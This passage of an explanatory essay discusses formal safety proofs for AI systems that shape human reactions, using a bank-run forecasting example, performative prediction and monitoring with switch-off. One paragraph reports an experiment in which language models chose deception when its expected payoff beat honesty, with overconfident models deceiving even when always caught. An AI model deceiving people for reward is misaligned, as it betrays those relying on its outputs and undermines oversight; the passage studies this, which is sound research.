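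If larger shocks are possible but rare, the engineer can still prove a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the bank has 10,000 depositors who decide independently once they have seen the forecast. Even after a forecast of 20%, the chance that more than 20% withdraw is only about 1 in 6,000. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof within it holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 6,000, this lower bound is about 96% over 250 working days. The true probability is much higher, because the forecast is usually close to 10%. But real depositors do not decide independently, because one piece of news may move thousands of them at once. With noise as large as in the earlier example of escapes, the range gives no protection, and the engineer can only estimate how long the calm will last.

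### What does "reachable" include?

The reachable set contains every state the system can enter, so a proof about this set has to specify where people's beliefs can start, how they learn, what signals they may see and how large the shocks can be. The proof must also cover paths that never settle at an equilibrium.

The proof for the bank assumes that the first forecast is at most 20%. If the system goes live the morning after 45% of depositors have withdrawn, it publishes 45% and the run continues. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that introducing a powerful AI system changes the game people are playing, and that its timing, scale and interface may determine which equilibrium they settle into. The proof therefore needs to cover the launch.

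The proof still works if depositors expect an average of past counts, even one that gives recent counts more weight, because a weighted average of numbers below 20% is also below 20%. It fails if they expect trends to continue, as many participants in laboratory markets did. If 15% withdrew two days ago and 20% yesterday, they expect 25% today, and 23.5% withdraw without any shock.

Public announcements can also break the proof. If a newspaper forecasts that 90% of depositors will withdraw, those who expected 10% will expect more than 20% if they give the forecast a weight above 12.5%. The bank could stop its own system from publishing any forecast above 20%, but during a run the system would then have to mislead people or say nothing. The bank cannot control rumours in this way, so the proof has to assume a limit on how many people believe them, and the engineer needs evidence for that limit.

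A system may also have only one equilibrium and never reach it. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models several learners that predict an outcome as a weighted average of some features, where higher predictions lower the outcome. After each round, every learner shifts weight towards the features that would have reduced its error. Only one set of weights is stable, and a given number of learners will reach it if they adjust slowly enough. But in some cases, at any fixed speed of adjustment, adding enough learners makes the process chaotic, so tiny differences in starting points lead to very different paths.

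Suppose two unrelated features are equally useful, each learner lowers the outcome by as much as it predicts, and the learning rate is 0.1. The only equilibrium gives each feature half the weight. Eighteen learners settle there, but twenty overshoot by more each time, until the weight on each feature swings between 31% and 69%. A claim that no feature ever gets more than 60% of the weight would be true in equilibrium but false with twenty learners.

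The reaction map may change over time. Trivedi and colleagues point out that companies can update AI systems within days, while people's skills, habits and laws change over weeks, months or years. They describe radiologists who become worse at catching an AI system's mistakes as they come to rely on it. A proof that assumed radiologists would catch those mistakes might be valid at launch and wrong a few years later.

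### Changing the system

The bank could also try to remove the bad equilibria. In the variant of the running example where the bank insures a share of deposits, both the 40% and the 90% equilibria disappear once the share is above 25%. The engineer still needs an invariant range to prove the claim, because withdrawals can stay high for weeks. If the bank insures 26% and a rumour makes everyone expect withdrawals of 90%, they fall back towards 10% but take more than ten weeks to drop below 20%. They almost stall near 65%, where the old equilibria merged. Insurance makes the proof easier, because at 26% the range from 0% to 20% tolerates shocks of about 2.1 points instead of 1.4.

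Another option is to change the forecaster. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest penalizing learners for moving far from a fixed reference point, which weakens their reactions to each other. At the bank, the system could publish 93% of the previous count plus 7% of a fixed value of 10%. The only stable forecast would then be 10%, and repeated forecasts would reach it from any starting point. But after a day when 90% withdrew, the system would publish 84.4%, which is still alarming and less accurate than the real count. The scheme also works only if depositors go by the forecast and ignore the queue outside.

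Xu and colleagues recommend changing what the AI system can believe. In another of their experiments, an honest choice earned 10 points, while a deceptive one earned 100 if it went undetected and lost 100 if it was caught. Deception earns more on average than honesty only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Models whose instructions made them overconfident kept deceiving even when they were caught every time. Models whose instructions made them pessimistic almost never deceived, even when nobody was checking. The experiment shows that instructions can override evidence over 50 rounds, but it doesn't show that training can install such beliefs permanently. The approach also doesn't help with depositors, because engineers can't design their beliefs.

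Safety is easiest to prove if the safe choice is best whatever other people do. Full deposit insurance achieves this in the Diamond–Dybvig model, and so does keeping π at or below the threshold in Graber's model. The proof then has to assume that people understand the payoffs and believe they will receive them, but it needs no assumption about which equilibrium they expect or how they learn.

### Can a model of people support a proof?

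Several recent papers doubt that a safety proof can cover how people react. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that AI agents cannot be completely verified, though safe agents may be possible. It says safety depends partly on how behaviour spreads through a population, which it considers inherently unpredictable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that feedback loops and tipping points make the effects of any intervention in society hard to predict. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a model would also have to allow for differences between people and for laws and norms that change along with the technology.

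Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. Second, if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

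The second reply does not help much here because it applies to harm that an AI system plans, and depositors can cause a bank run that nobody planned, wanted or predicted. The first is hard to apply when it is uncertain which equilibrium will occur. An engineer can give a run a probability of 1%, but ten calm years are poor evidence for that number. The third reply is convincing because a regulator can check and dispute a statement such as "Withdrawals stay at or below 20% if no shock exceeds 1.4 points, nobody believes a forecast above 20% and nobody follows trends."

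Some engineers already prefer this kind of conditional guarantee to reasoning about equilibria. *FormIDEAble* (2026) builds on earlier software that helps machines cooperate with people by taking their social groups into account. The earlier software chose its strategies by equilibrium reasoning and could not guarantee that constraints such as time limits would always hold. The new version makes these constraints explicit and looks for strategies that reach a goal within a given cost without breaking them. The guarantee still depends on how accurately the model describes people's behavior.

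Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs, switching it off or moving to a backup if the world model seems wrong, and approving it only for a limited time before checking it again. Monitoring would work well against the slow run at the bank, where withdrawals pass 20% on the tenth day and 40% only on the 36th, which leaves almost four weeks to act. It would do little against a rumour that everyone acts on within a day. Switching off the forecaster would not stop a run that had already passed 40%, and depositors who noticed that the forecasts had stopped might take that as bad news.
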